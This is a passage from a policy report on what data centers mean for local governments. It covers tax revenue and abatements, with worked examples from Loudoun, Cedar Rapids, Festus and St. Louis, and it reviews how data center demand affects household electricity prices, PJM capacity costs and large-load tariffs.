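- **Harm outside the budget.** PFM names noise, spoiled views and carbon emissions, but puts no price on them.

Some of these corrections go too far. Many of the 3,010 workers, and many of the 650, would have lived in the county anyway or don't live there at all, so the cost per worker may be too high even for the jobs it covers. Loudoun and Prince William collect more than they spend under every version of the calculation. But another county can't use the ratio to estimate its own gain, especially if it can't tax servers at $4.15 per $100.

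For a budget, subtracting costs from revenue is more useful than calculating their ratio. Loudoun's 2020 gain was about $450 million before the loss of school aid and about $380 million after it, whether the lost aid is counted as a cost or as a reduction in revenue.

### Loudoun, Prince William and Quincy

Loudoun is still the best-documented success. Data centers paid $1.3 billion in property tax across Northern Virginia in 2024, according to NVTC. Prince William received $280 million for that tax year, so Loudoun's share was probably around $1 billion. McDowell puts it at $1.2 billion in *Loudoun County embraces data center boom to generate billions in tax revenue*.

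The county has used the money both to cut tax rates and to expand services. Its real property rate fell from $1.285 per $100 in 2008 to $0.805 in 2025. NVTC calculates that without data centers the rate would have to be $1.537. That would raise the tax bill on the average home, which the county estimated at $6,280 for 2025, to about $12,000. This probably overstates the saving, because the calculation keeps county spending the same. Without data centers, Loudoun might have hired fewer people or had other businesses on the land. The county itself says only that the rate would likely be more than $1.

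The county also depends heavily on one industry. Data centers generated 38% of general fund revenue in the county administrator's proposed budget for fiscal 2026, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. A 10% fall in their payments would remove almost 4% of the fund. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) warns of "extreme imbalances" in a tax base where data centers make up 71% of business property. It also shows departmental spending growing by an average of 10% a year since fiscal 2023, up from 8% in the five years before. If spending keeps growing at that pace, the county would face a shortfall even if data center revenue held steady. The county kept its real property tax rate unchanged this year, but the average homeowner's bill is still due to rise by about $141 because homes are worth more.

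Prince William's experience suggests that a county with a strong location can tax servers at higher rates than its advisers expect. In 2019 PFM warned that raising the rate on computer equipment from $1.25 to $3.70 per $100 would probably hurt the industry. The county raised the rate in steps instead, and Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* reports that the board has now voted to raise it from $4.15 to $4.50. Data center tax revenue rose 68%, from $166.4 million in tax year 2023 to $280.2 million in 2024, according to WTOP's *Prince William County’s data center tax revenue jumps nearly 70%*. Higher rates may account for part of that increase. A rural county trying to attract its first data center has less room to raise rates, because a company that hasn't built there yet can more easily choose another site.

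Most places with data centers earn far less from them than Loudoun does. JLARC found that among Virginia localities with relatively mature data center markets, the industry's share of total local revenue ranged from under 1% to 31%, with Loudoun the highest. Some localities had cut their tax rates sharply to attract data centers.

Among the favorable cases, Quincy, Washington, is the most like a rural county. Route Fifty reports that property taxes from about 30 data centers are paying for ongoing public construction in what was once a poor farming town. The article gives no budget figures, so readers can't tell from it how much each resident gains or how much of the town's revenue depends on the industry. Washington has long limited growth in most regular levies to 1% a year plus an allowance for new construction, so a steady series of new data center buildings is especially valuable there,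 and one campus that stops growing after it opens wouldn't have the same effect.

### The example campus after the cost of services

A county can replace the average cost per worker with its own list of what the campus would need. These are assumed figures for the example:

| Cost to the county | Amount |
|---|---|
| Schools and other services for 60 workers and their families | $600,000 a year |
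| Fire equipment and specialist training | $500,000 a year |
| Staff time for appraisal, inspection and monitoring | $300,000 a year |
| Road upkeep | $100,000 a year |
| New road at opening | $5 million once |

Together these costs have a present value of about $25 million over 20 years. They would have to be several times higher to cancel the tax revenue, even in a state that exempts servers. The way the state and the assessor treat servers makes a much bigger difference:

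| Treatment of servers | Tax, present value | After services |
|---|---|---|
| Taxed, replaced every five years | $345 million | $320 million |
| Taxed, replaced every seven years | $296 million | $271 million |
| Taxed on the faster schedule, replaced every five years | $252 million | $227 million |
| Exempt | $136 million | $111 million |

All four cases assume that the campus runs for 20 years, that its buildings keep their value and that local governments can spend all the tax revenue. If the state cut school aid by 15% of the new tax revenue, as Virginia in effect did to Loudoun, local governments in the first case would lose another $52 million.

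## Tax breaks and whether the project would have come without them

The example campus brings local governments $320 million after the cost of services only if the company pays full tax, and many companies ask for a discount. Whether a discount pays off depends on the chance that the company comes only because of it. This chance is called the but-for share, written here as p. Nobody outside the company knows p, so the county has to estimate it.

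### When an abatement pays

Let R be the full tax on the project and A the part the county would forgive. Assume that the company will certainly come if it gets the deal. The county then collects R − A. If the county offers nothing, the company still comes with probability 1 − p and pays R, so the expected revenue is (1 − p)R. The deal brings in more only if

R − A > (1 − p)R, which simplifies to p > A ÷ R

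A county that forgives 45% of the tax needs to be more than 45% sure that the company would not come without the tax break.

The example campus would owe an average of $25 million a year in tax, $15 million of it on servers. If the county abates 75% of the equipment tax, the campus would owe $11.25 million less a year (0.75 × $15 million), a 45% reduction in its total bill.

| But-for share | Expected yearly tax with no deal | Yearly tax with the deal |
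|---|---|---|
| 2% | $24.5 million | $13.75 million |
| 25% | $18.75 million | $13.75 million |
| 30% | $17.5 million | $13.75 million |
| 45% | $13.75 million | $13.75 million |
| 90% | $2.5 million | $13.75 million |

These figures average two possible outcomes. At a but-for share of 25%, a board that refuses the deal has a 75% chance of receiving $25 million a year and a 25% chance of receiving nothing. A cautious board might reasonably pay something to avoid that risk, though probably not $5 million a year.

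The county should also count gains and losses other than taxes. If N stands for all other local gains minus service costs and harms, the condition becomes p > A ÷ (R + N). Services for the example campus, including its road, cost about $1.8 million a year, and residents gain about $0.6 million in pay. N is therefore about −$1.2 million, which raises the threshold to 47%. If noise also did $2 million a year of harm to neighbors, the threshold would be 52%. It would be higher still if the campus displaced another business that would have used the land, because the county would lose that business's taxes too.

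The length of the deal matters more than any of these. If the abatement ended after ten years and the company then paid full tax for another ten, the threshold would fall to 27% in present value. If the campus closed when the abatement ended, the threshold would go back to about 45%.

A county can also offer a smaller tax break. Abating half the equipment tax would leave the county with $17.5 million a year instead of $13.75 million. The smaller offer brings in more on average if the company has at least a 79% chance of accepting it (13.75 ÷ 17.5).

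### Evidence on the but-for share

The best-known estimates come from Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organization. *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik 2018) reviews 34 estimates for business incentives of all kinds and finds that typical incentives change between 2% and 25% of location decisions. It adds that many of the studies are biased toward overestimating the effect. The deal for the example campus loses money at either end of the range.

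The range is a sensible starting point for a county, but it describes typical incentives. Data center deals often forgive most of the tax on very expensive equipment, and a bigger tax break should change more decisions. A 90% abatement could therefore have a higher but-for share than the incentives Bartik reviewed.

State evaluations differ widely on how much data center investment depends on tax breaks. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using Virginia's sales-tax exemption would not have come to the state without it. A 2022 evaluation for Georgia's state auditors put the share there at about 30%. The example campus's deal would make money if Virginia's share applied to it, but would lose money if Georgia's did.

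Both figures are statewide estimates, so they don't transfer easily to a county. A company that would stay in Virginia without a tax break might still move ten miles to a neighboring county with the same power lines. The share of projects that depend on a tax break could therefore be higher for a county than for its state.

In a Brookings brief, Bahar and Wright report that state incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in hyperscale counties and 62% in colocation counties. These percentages don't measure how many projects came because of the incentives, since a 2% discount could make no difference to a company or could decide between two equally good sites. Still, they suggest that incentives matter less to hyperscale companies, which the brief says choose sites for power, land and fiber. Incentives may matter more for colocation data centers, which bring fewer jobs.

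The percentages also depend on what counts as investment. The example campus would save $225 million over 20 years, which is 22.5% of the cost of its buildings but only about 2% of the $11 billion the company would spend on buildings and servers.

Subsidies cost more for each job they create when most of the projects would have come without them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* puts data center subsidies at $1.4 million to $2.1 million per permanent job. If the subsidies were decisive for a quarter of projects, each job they created would cost $5.6 million to $8.4 million.

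Incentives can bring better returns in other industries. Bartik and colleagues estimate a median benefit-cost ratio of 1.47 for 50 clean energy projects in Upjohn Institute's *When do public subsidies for clean energy projects pay off*. Upjohn Institute's *New study* lists ways to improve returns, including avoiding high tax incentives per job and spending more on job training and infrastructure. Data centers do badly on incentives per job because most of what they offer a county is tax revenue rather than jobs.

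### The case for offering a break

Developers and many local officials reply that places compete for data centers. Tiffany O'Donnell, the mayor of Cedar Rapids, Iowa, told The Gazette that the city loses if it doesn't compete. An official interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists called incentives necessary for data centers, but also warned that a place that gives away too much tax revenue loses its main reason for wanting one.

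The industry's better argument is that a data center owes tax on a new set of servers every few years, while a manufacturer may keep a machine for 20 years. These taxes are large enough to affect a choice of site. The $11.25 million abatement for the example campus is worth about 1.3 cents for every kilowatt-hour the campus uses, and a company would notice a difference of that size in its electricity price. But cheaper power at a rival site could cancel out the whole abatement.

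When Nebius asked Independence, Missouri, for its 90% tax abatement, the company's lawyer told the council that projects like this borrow against future earnings and can't finance their taxes, The Beacon reported. Without the abatement, the lawyer said, the project was unlikely to proceed "at the same level of investment, if at all."

The city's analysis estimated the full tax at $6.9 billion over 20 years, of which the deal would forgive $6.26 billion. To justify the deal on tax revenue alone, the council needed to be 91% sure that Nebius wouldn't come without it. The lawyer's answer also didn't rule out a smaller project. If Nebius had built a tenth of the campus and paid the full rate, it would have paid about $690 million, more than the $651.5 million expected under the deal.

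That comparison leaves out the city's utilities, which pass part of their revenue to its general fund. Officials expected these payments to reach about $30 million a year at full build-out. If the city received that amount in all 20 years, the required but-for share would fall to about 83%, and the full project with the abatement would leave the city better off than an unabated version smaller than about a sixth of the campus. Justifying the deal would still require strong evidence that Nebius had no acceptable alternative.

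A company has an incentive to say it needs the tax break, so a council should ask for evidence it can check, such as a written offer from a rival site, a comparison of power costs and connection dates at both sites, and the company's own forecast with and without the tax break. Money already spent can also show how committed the company is. Crews were preparing the Independence site before the council voted, which suggests that Nebius was fairly committed, although it may have expected to win the vote.

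### Cedar Rapids, Festus and St. Louis

Developers often offer a community fund alongside a tax break. Its size means little until someone compares it with the tax forgiven.

| | Cedar Rapids | Festus | St. Louis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local tax break | 70% of new property tax rebated for 20 years per phase | Equipment tax cut by 100% in years 1–5, 95% in years 6–15 and 75% in years 16–25 | None |
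| Tax forgiven | $529 million for two phases; up to $1 billion for seven | Not in the city attorney's public summary | None |
| Developer's payments | $12 million for two phases; at most $18 million | $40 million over ten years, plus up to $5 million for a firehouse | About $15 million |
| Expected tax after the break | About $471 million for two phases | $800 million over 25 years, including payments in lieu of taxes | $432 million over ten years |

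Corridor Business Journal's *Cedar Rapids council approves development agreement for QTS data center project* shows that the $529 million in rebates for the Cedar Rapids project covers its first two phases. The developer, QTS, pays $300,000 a year per phase for 20 years, or $12 million for those two phases, which is about 2 cents for each dollar rebated. The usual comparison of $529 million in rebates with an $18 million fund mixes two versions of the project.

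The plan has since grown to as many as seven phases. Corridor Business Journal's *Scope of QTS data project in Cedar Rapids continuing to grow* reports that the city now expects $2 billion in property tax and up to $1 billion in rebates, but the fund is still capped at $18 million. QTS also gets back 75% of the franchise fees that the city collects on its electricity. The tax forecast seems to assume a much bigger campus than the $1.75 billion one the city described, because the expected tax exceeds that investment. QTS has spoken of investing $10 billion in total.

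After subtracting the fund payments, Cedar Rapids gives up about 52% of the tax on the first two phases, so p must exceed 52%. O'Donnell argues that the city should look further ahead, because the campus would pay at least $100 million a year once the rebates end. If it paid that much for ten years, and the earlier payments were spread evenly, p would only have to exceed about a third at a 4% discount rate. This is a fair reason to prefer a rebate with an end date, but the argument depends on what the buildings are worth after 20 years.

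In Festus, Missouri, the developer CRG pays full tax on buildings and little on equipment. Leader Publications' *Council OKs data center agreement* describes payments of $3 million a year for five years, then $5 million a year for another five. An earlier Leader Publications article says the payments continue only while the project receives its tax abatement from the local port authority. The payments therefore partly make up for lost tax and are not an additional benefit.

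The city attorney's summary leaves out the forgiven amount, but the schedule gives an idea of its scale. Under that schedule, the example campus, whose equipment tax averages $15 million a year, would be forgiven $330 million over 25 years, about eight times the $40 million in payments.

Festus residents have also heard very different revenue forecasts. KRPS (2026) quotes the city attorney's estimate of $80 million a year for the city and nearby taxing districts, even with a "five year" abatement. The Leader's total of $800 million over 25 years averages $32 million a year. Only the 100% stage of the abatement lasts five years. A council should resolve these differences before it votes.

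The attorney told residents that a data center could still be built without the city's agreement. This suggests that the agreement mainly gave the city payments and site restrictions. It doesn't show that CRG would have built without a tax break, because the port authority's abatement is a separate decision. On October 15, CRG's president said that preliminary work was tentatively on track for November (Carbery, 2026, *Data center work tentatively on tap; CRG president gives Festus project update*).

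St. Louis got a developer to promise not to seek local tax abatement for a data center near the old Armory building. The city says it knows of no other community benefits agreement for a data center without city or county incentives. *Armory Innovation Data Center Project*, a summary of the terms, estimates that $254.5 million of the $432.3 million in revenue will come from personal property tax, the tax that Festus mostly gives up. If revenue falls short, the developer owes only 15 cents for each missing dollar.

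If the project is built, it will show that at least one developer was willing to come without a local tax break. Construction isn't certain yet, because opponents appealed the city's permit, according to the St. Louis American's *Armory data center approval challenged* (2026). A site in the middle of a city may also have advantages that a rural county can't match.

Nearby Ferguson took the opposite approach when its council voted 4–3 in September for up to $1.5 billion in tax incentives, as Brown (2026) reports in *Ferguson approves $1.8 billion data center project*. The two deals show that terms can vary widely within one metropolitan area, but the sites and developers differ, so comparing them doesn't show what Ferguson could have obtained with a smaller offer.

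### State sales-tax exemptions

The promise in St. Louis covers local abatements but doesn't mention a separate tax break that Missouri offers. As Missouri Budget Project's *Data Centers Without Guardrails Can Cost State and Local Governments Billions* explains, qualifying data centers pay no state or local sales tax on equipment, construction materials or electricity. A new facility can get this exemption for up to 15 years if it invests $25 million and creates ten well-paid jobs.

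Most states have a similar exemption. For the example campus, exempting servers from a 6% sales tax would give up $150 million in revenue each time the company bought a full set, or $600 million over 20 years.

| State | Latest yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion |
| Virginia | $1.9 billion |
| Texas | $1 billion |

LeRoy gave these figures in February. Brookings gives $1.6 billion for Virginia in fiscal 2025. According to AIER's *Plan of Record*, a student research draft, the totals differ because $1.6 billion is the state's share and $1.9 billion includes local sales tax.

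States have repeatedly underestimated these costs. Georgia's cost is 664% above its original projection, according to the Missouri Budget Project. Missouri based its first estimate on a single company investing no more than $25 million. The figures are still incomplete. The State of Georgia had to estimate some years from construction spending, partly because many annual reports were never filed. Fortune (2026), citing Good Jobs First, reports that at least 14 states failed to disclose how much revenue they lose.

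LeRoy says states lose between 52 and 91 cents of every dollar they forgo and recover the rest through other taxes. The formula helps explain why. With a full exemption, A equals R, so the treasury comes out ahead only if p > R ÷ (R + N), where N is now the other state tax the project brings in. The example campus would save an average of $30 million a year in sales tax. Even if it brought the state $3 million a year in other taxes, p would have to exceed 91%.

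The county could collect $25 million a year in property tax while the state gave up $30 million in sales tax. If the state has 4 million households, the county's 20,000 bear only 0.5% of that loss, about $150,000 a year. County officials therefore have good reason to support an exemption that costs the state more than the county gains. The Federation of American Scientists found that in Warrenton, Missouri, $30 million in promised payments to the county's emergency services board depends on approval of the state exemption.

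A state's residents can come out ahead even when its treasury loses money, because they also benefit from local property tax. Data centers in Northern Virginia paid $1.3 billion in local property tax in 2024. Ignoring service costs and other benefits, Virginians as a whole would gain more from that revenue than they lost to the $1.9 billion exemption if the exemption caused more than about 59% of the investment. JLARC's estimate of 90% is well above that threshold, while Georgia's 30% is below it.

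## Electricity demand and who pays for it

A data center can also raise or lower what residents pay for electricity, but the county board that votes on a tax break does not set most electricity rates.

### From megawatts to a year's electricity

The example campus would use 876,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year (100 megawatts × 1.25 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). That is as much as 80,000 homes use, at about 11 megawatt-hours per home. Georgia Tech gives the same number of homes for a single large data center. The campus would use four times as much electricity as all the households in its county.

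News reports and applications often confuse requested capacity, peak demand, and average use, which are all measured in megawatts. Suppose a company asks its utility to reserve 200 megawatts, to leave room for a second phase. Its campus uses 125 megawatts at peak, when every server is busy, and 100 megawatts on average. The utility builds the substation and lines for 200 megawatts, the region needs enough power plants to cover 125, and the fuel bill depends on the average of 100. A resident who estimated annual use by multiplying the requested capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year would get twice the electricity the campus uses.

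### How one customer changes everyone's bill

Power lines and power plants cost about the same to own however much electricity they carry or produce. A new customer who can use existing equipment helps pay for it, so the price for everyone else can fall. If the utility first has to build new plants and lines, its total cost goes up and the price can rise. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) work out that, as long as nothing stops utilities from building, the average price falls if the extra fuel and capacity for the new demand cost less per kilowatt-hour than the current average.

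Suppose the utility that would serve the example campus sells 2 million megawatt-hours a year to its other customers, whose combined demand peaks at 450 megawatts. Its plants and lines cost $160 million a year, and fuel and purchased power cost $40 per megawatt-hour, so the average price is 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the campus would pay about $70 million a year toward plants and lines, after covering its own fuel and purchased power. The average price therefore falls if the new plants and lines needed to serve the campus cost less than $70 million a year, and rises if they cost more. If they cost $50 million a year, it falls to 11.3 cents.

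Households don't pay the average price, though. For an investor-owned utility, the state commission decides in a rate case how much each group of customers pays. The utility sorts its costs into generation, long-distance transmission and local distribution. It then works out whether each cost depends on energy used, demand at the peak, or the number of customers, and gives households, businesses and large industrial users their shares on that basis. The choice of method can matter more than the cost of the new equipment. Here are four ways to divide the same $210 million of fixed costs, assuming that all the other customers pay the same price:

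| Method | Campus's share | Price for other customers | A $150 monthly bill becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By energy used over the year | $64 million | 11.3 cents | $141 |
| By demand in the peak hour | $46 million | 12.2 cents | $153 |
| By demand in the peak hour, when the campus runs on its own generators | $0 | 14.5 cents | $181 |
| Campus pays for all the new equipment and its peak-hour share of the old | $85 million | 10.3 cents | $128 |

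The average price across all customers, including the campus, is 11.3 cents in every row. So even if household bills went up, a utility could accurately announce that the data center had lowered its average price.

The $181 bill is an extreme case, since utilities rarely allocate all their fixed costs based on demand in a single hour. But charges based on peak demand do give large customers a reason to use less grid power during peaks. In Texas, large customers have long been able to cut their transmission charges by reducing their grid use during a few summer peaks. A data center with backup generators can do this without shutting down, though running the generators adds some air pollution nearby.

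Where utilities buy power in a wholesale market, new data centers can also raise other customers' bills by increasing the wholesale price, however fixed costs are divided. The most expensive plant needed at a given moment usually sets the price for all the power sold. If new data centers raised the average wholesale price from $40 to $45 per megawatt-hour, the other customers in the example would pay $10 million a year more, even if the campus paid for every new line.

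### What the studies found

Watten and colleagues measured the effect on prices by comparing states. Yue and Zeng (*Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*) and Alvarez and colleagues compared counties. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, 2026) simulated the 2030 Texas grid.

| | Data | Effect on electricity prices |
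|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | States, 2015–2024 | Residential prices down about 0.4% for each 10% more data center capacity |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties where the utility's territory is small enough to isolate the effect | Up about 5% after a data center starts operating |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Counties, 1995–2020 | Up by 2005 and in every later period; close to zero when compared within a state |
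| Alvarez and colleagues, revised version | Counties | Up, but only later |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulation of Texas with 38.9 gigawatts of announced data centers | Household cost up 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October |

Companies look for cheap power when choosing sites for data centers, so a simple comparison can make it seem that data centers lower prices. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues use an instrumental variable, the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables usually follow highways, and data centers locate near fiber, so the 1947 plan helps predict where data centers were built. The analysis adjusts for population and economic output because highways affect those too.

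The highway plan predicts data centers only loosely, which weakens the estimate. The first-stage F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 7.9, below the customary minimum of 10. After allowing for this, the plausible range is a price cut of 0.14% to 1.2% for each 10% of extra capacity. The plan also never changes, so the method can't compare a state with itself over time and instead compares states in the same region. If states with more planned highway have cheaper power for some other lasting reason, such as terrain that makes lines cheap to build, the estimated effect of data centers will include that difference. When Watten and colleagues compared each state with itself, without using the highway plan, the effect shrank to about 0.03% for each 10% of extra capacity.

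Watten and colleagues also say that data centers cut the average household's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but they base that figure on their estimate for the whole decade. Their estimate for 2019–2024 is about half as large and would give a cut of less than 3%. Two of the three economists work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which generally benefit from selling more power. The finding that data centers didn't raise average state prices in those years is more convincing than the finding that they lowered them.

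Yue and Zeng say the 5% increase they estimate is "not universal", because most utility territories cover several counties and rate rules differ. The utilities they could study are probably smaller than average, and one data center is a much bigger change for a small utility than for one that serves half a state, so their estimate is most relevant to a county with its own cooperative or city-owned utility.

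In the May version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues report that a roughly 2.7-fold rise in a county's data center revenue increased its electricity price by 0.9% by 2020. The effect may really be 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same paper gives the average county's price increase from 1995 to 2020 as 3.8%, but the average US price rose by about half, from roughly 7 to 10.5 cents, so an increase of 3.8 cents would fit much better. In either unit, the effect almost disappears when they compare counties only with others in the same state. Much of it may reflect states such as California and New York, which have many college-educated cities and where power became expensive for other reasons. In the revised version, they again find higher prices, but the increase emerges later.

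Zhou and colleagues assume that all 371 announced Texas projects open by 2030 and run close to full power all summer. Under these assumptions, a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $16 more a month, or about 1.6 cents more per kilowatt-hour. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase, and transmission charges for the other 32%. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on which past year's weather the model uses. It falls to 0.92 cents if companies can build gas plants next to the data centers, and rises to 1.87 cents if data centers pay no share of transmission costs. If cancellations left only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 60% as large.

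The site also matters a lot in the simulation. Adding 5 gigawatts of data centers near Houston without any new infrastructure leaves 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet in a season. Adding the same amount near Childress, a small town in northwest Texas, leaves more than 500 times as much demand unmet. Delivering power to a site on cheap rural land can therefore be expensive, and a county should find out who would pay for it.

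### Capacity costs in PJM

The clearest recent increase in costs is in PJM, the grid operator for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Besides electricity itself, PJM's market includes capacity, a commitment by power plant owners to be available when the grid needs them. An auction sets the price, and customers pay for the capacity through their bills. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results, with years running from June to May:

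| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought × price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

The independent monitor of the PJM market attributes $6.3 billion of the latest capacity auction's total cost to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of the total, according to BTW Media. Customers don't necessarily pay the whole amount. PJM (2026) notes that some suppliers own power plants or have private contracts, so the auction price doesn't fully affect them.

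Capacity for a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the grid's peak costs about $240 a year at the latest price, up from about $20 at the 2024/25 price. If the household's supplier bought all its capacity at auction, the increase would add about $18 a month to the bill. Not all of that increase is due to data centers, and capacity is only one part of the cost of power. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that total wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had reviewed by August.

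High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but the latest auction secured only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) explains that investors are wary because they don't know how much data center demand will materialize or how PJM will change its rules. PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, which means a higher risk of outages as well as a higher price. Utility Dive reports that the monitor estimates the 2027/28 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without a price cap.

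PJM buys enough capacity to meet forecast demand, so some of this capacity may be for data centers that are never built. In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) warned that utilities were asking PJM to add far more large customers to its forecast than ever before, at a cost of billions of dollars to other customers. Last month, the monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its next auction over the same problem (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). The advocates for Maryland and four other states are now asking federal regulators to postpone it (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, 2026). PJM wants to hold the auction on December 9 as planned.

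There is also a dispute over who should pay to close the gap. PJM had planned a special purchase of extra supply for this fall, but postponed it after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved only part of the plan. The commission was mainly concerned about how to divide the cost, according to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026). BTW Media reports that the monitor has proposed that new data centers either come with their own generation or get their power through separate 15-year contracts.

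A county in PJM would hardly change its residents' capacity charges by rejecting the example campus, whose 125 megawatts equal 0.08% of the capacity PJM needs. If the company built elsewhere in PJM instead, rejection wouldn't change those charges at all. Residents also pay for the effect of data centers in Virginia whether or not their own county hosts one. The county's cost-benefit analysis should therefore count only the part of the increase in capacity charges that its decision would cause. The regional increase is a reason to take part in state and federal rate cases.

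### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement is due to timing. The data in Watten and colleagues end in 2024, before PJM's first big price increase took effect in June 2025. For most of the years they cover, demand was growing slowly and many utilities had spare capacity. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse their result, and list several that already exist, including long waits for gas turbines, scarce transformers and tariffs on solar panels.

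A new data center's effect on electricity prices depends partly on market rules. If a regulated utility charges customers the average cost of its own plants, a new customer can lower the price by sharing the fixed costs. In a competitive market like the one in Texas, prices depend more on the most expensive plant running, so extra demand can raise the price of every kilowatt-hour. Results from states with regulated utilities may therefore not apply to states with competitive markets, or the reverse.

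The size of the area studied also matters. A state's average price could fall slightly while customers of one small utility pay 5% more. But a cost shared across all of PJM is hard to detect by comparing one PJM county with another, because customers in both pay it.

Timing is a less satisfactory explanation. *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that existing customers are likely to lose in the short run, by an amount that depends on the market. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) finds signs that new generation follows about three years after a county's first data center. That estimate is very uncertain, and in the Northeast the relationship between data centers and new capacity is negative. Together, these papers would suggest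 an early price increase that fades as new plants open. But Alvarez and colleagues' revised results show prices rising later, so construction delays can't be the full explanation.

A county served by a regulated utility with spare capacity could reasonably expect electricity rates to change little, or to fall slightly if the data center pays its share of the costs. Rates are more likely to rise if the utility is small, has to build a lot of infrastructure for one customer, or buys power in a market where supply is tight.

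### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff is a set of electricity rates and contract terms that apply only to very large customers. Many utilities and state commissions adopted or proposed one in 2025 and 2026. The usual terms are a minimum monthly payment, a long contract, collateral (such as a bank guarantee) in case the customer can't pay, and a fee for leaving early. These terms mainly protect other customers from paying for equipment built for a data center that closes or uses less power than promised.

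Ohio's utility commission approved one of the best-known examples in July 2025, for the utility AEP Ohio. It covers new data centers larger than 25 megawatts:

| Term | AEP Ohio's requirement |
|---|---|
| Minimum payment | 85% of the capacity the customer signed up for, even if it uses less |
| Length | 12 years, including up to four years to build up to full demand |
| Financial security | Proof that the customer can meet its obligations |
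| Leaving early | An exit fee if the customer cancels the project or can't meet its obligations |

If the example campus reserved its peak demand of 125 megawatts, it would pay for at least 106 megawatts every month once it reached full demand. At an assumed charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, that is about $12.8 million a year. If it reserved 200 megawatts instead, it would pay for at least 170 megawatts, 45 more than it ever used. The tariff therefore discourages companies from requesting capacity they don't need. AEP Ohio said that data center requests in its territory fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000 after the tariff took effect.

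AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't own the power plants, so the tariff's minimum payment covers the cost of lines and substations but doesn't address higher capacity or wholesale prices. Virginia's regulators went further in November 2025, creating a new rate class for Dominion Energy's largest customers. Under 14-year contracts starting in 2027, these customers will have to pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution demand and 60% of their generation demand.

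The other limit is the length of the contract. Utilities often recover the cost of a transmission line over about 40 years. If they recover it evenly and the data center leaves after 12 years, other customers would have to cover the remaining 70%. A county can ask that the data center pay for dedicated equipment up front, which would remove that risk.

Voluntary promises are weaker than tariffs. Watten and colleagues note that the White House issued a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" in March 2026, which seven large technology companies signed. A local official should still check whether the utility has a tariff and whether the project is large enough to fall under it. A company can sometimes avoid a size threshold by splitting one campus into several smaller accounts, unless the tariff adds them together.

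### What to ask the utility

The utility may refuse to disclose a customer's contract, but it can usually answer most of these questions without naming a price:

- How much capacity has the company requested, and what peak demand and average use does the utility expect in each year?
- Which new lines, substations and power plants does the project need, what do they cost, and how much will the company pay before construction starts?
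- Does a large-load tariff apply? If so, does its minimum payment cover generation as well as lines, and how many years of payments does the collateral cover?
- Who guarantees the payments, the parent company or a company that exists only for this project?
- How does the utility divide fixed costs among customers, and could the data center reduce its share by running generators at peak times?
- How much of households' power does the utility buy at market prices, and when do its current supply contracts expire?
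- Will the data center cut its demand when the grid is short of power? PJM is developing rules under which large new customers could connect sooner if they agree to do this.
- What would a typical household bill be in each of the next ten years without the project, with the whole project, and with a project that stops at half its planned size?

The last question is the most useful because it makes the utility say what would happen without the data center. If the utility has no forecast of household bills, the county can ask the state commission to require one in the rate case, or ask the state's consumer advocate to request it. A city that owns its utility can make the forecast a condition of service.

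### The cost to the example county

If the average household in the example county pays $150 a month for electricity, a 5% price increase would add $7.50 a month, or $90 a year. The county's 20,000 households would together pay an extra $1.8 million a year, with a present value of about $24 million over 20 years. That is three times the $600,000 a year that residents would gain in pay, but much less than the $25 million a year the county would collect in property tax if it gave no tax break. The $1.8 million excludes the extra amount that local businesses, schools and hospitals would pay. If prices instead fell by 1%, households would save $360,000 a year.

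These totals assume that one utility serves the whole county, but a utility recovers its costs from its own customers, whichever county they live in. If the campus paid $1.8 million a year less than it cost to serve, and a small cooperative had to recover the difference from the county's 20,000 households alone, each would pay the full $7.50 a month. A utility with 200,000 households could spread the same amount at 75 cents each, and nine-tenths of the cost would fall on people outside the county. Some county residents might buy power from a different utility and pay none of it.

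## Water withdrawn and water consumed

Cooling a data center by evaporating water lowers its electricity use but moves some of the burden from the electric utility to the water utility.

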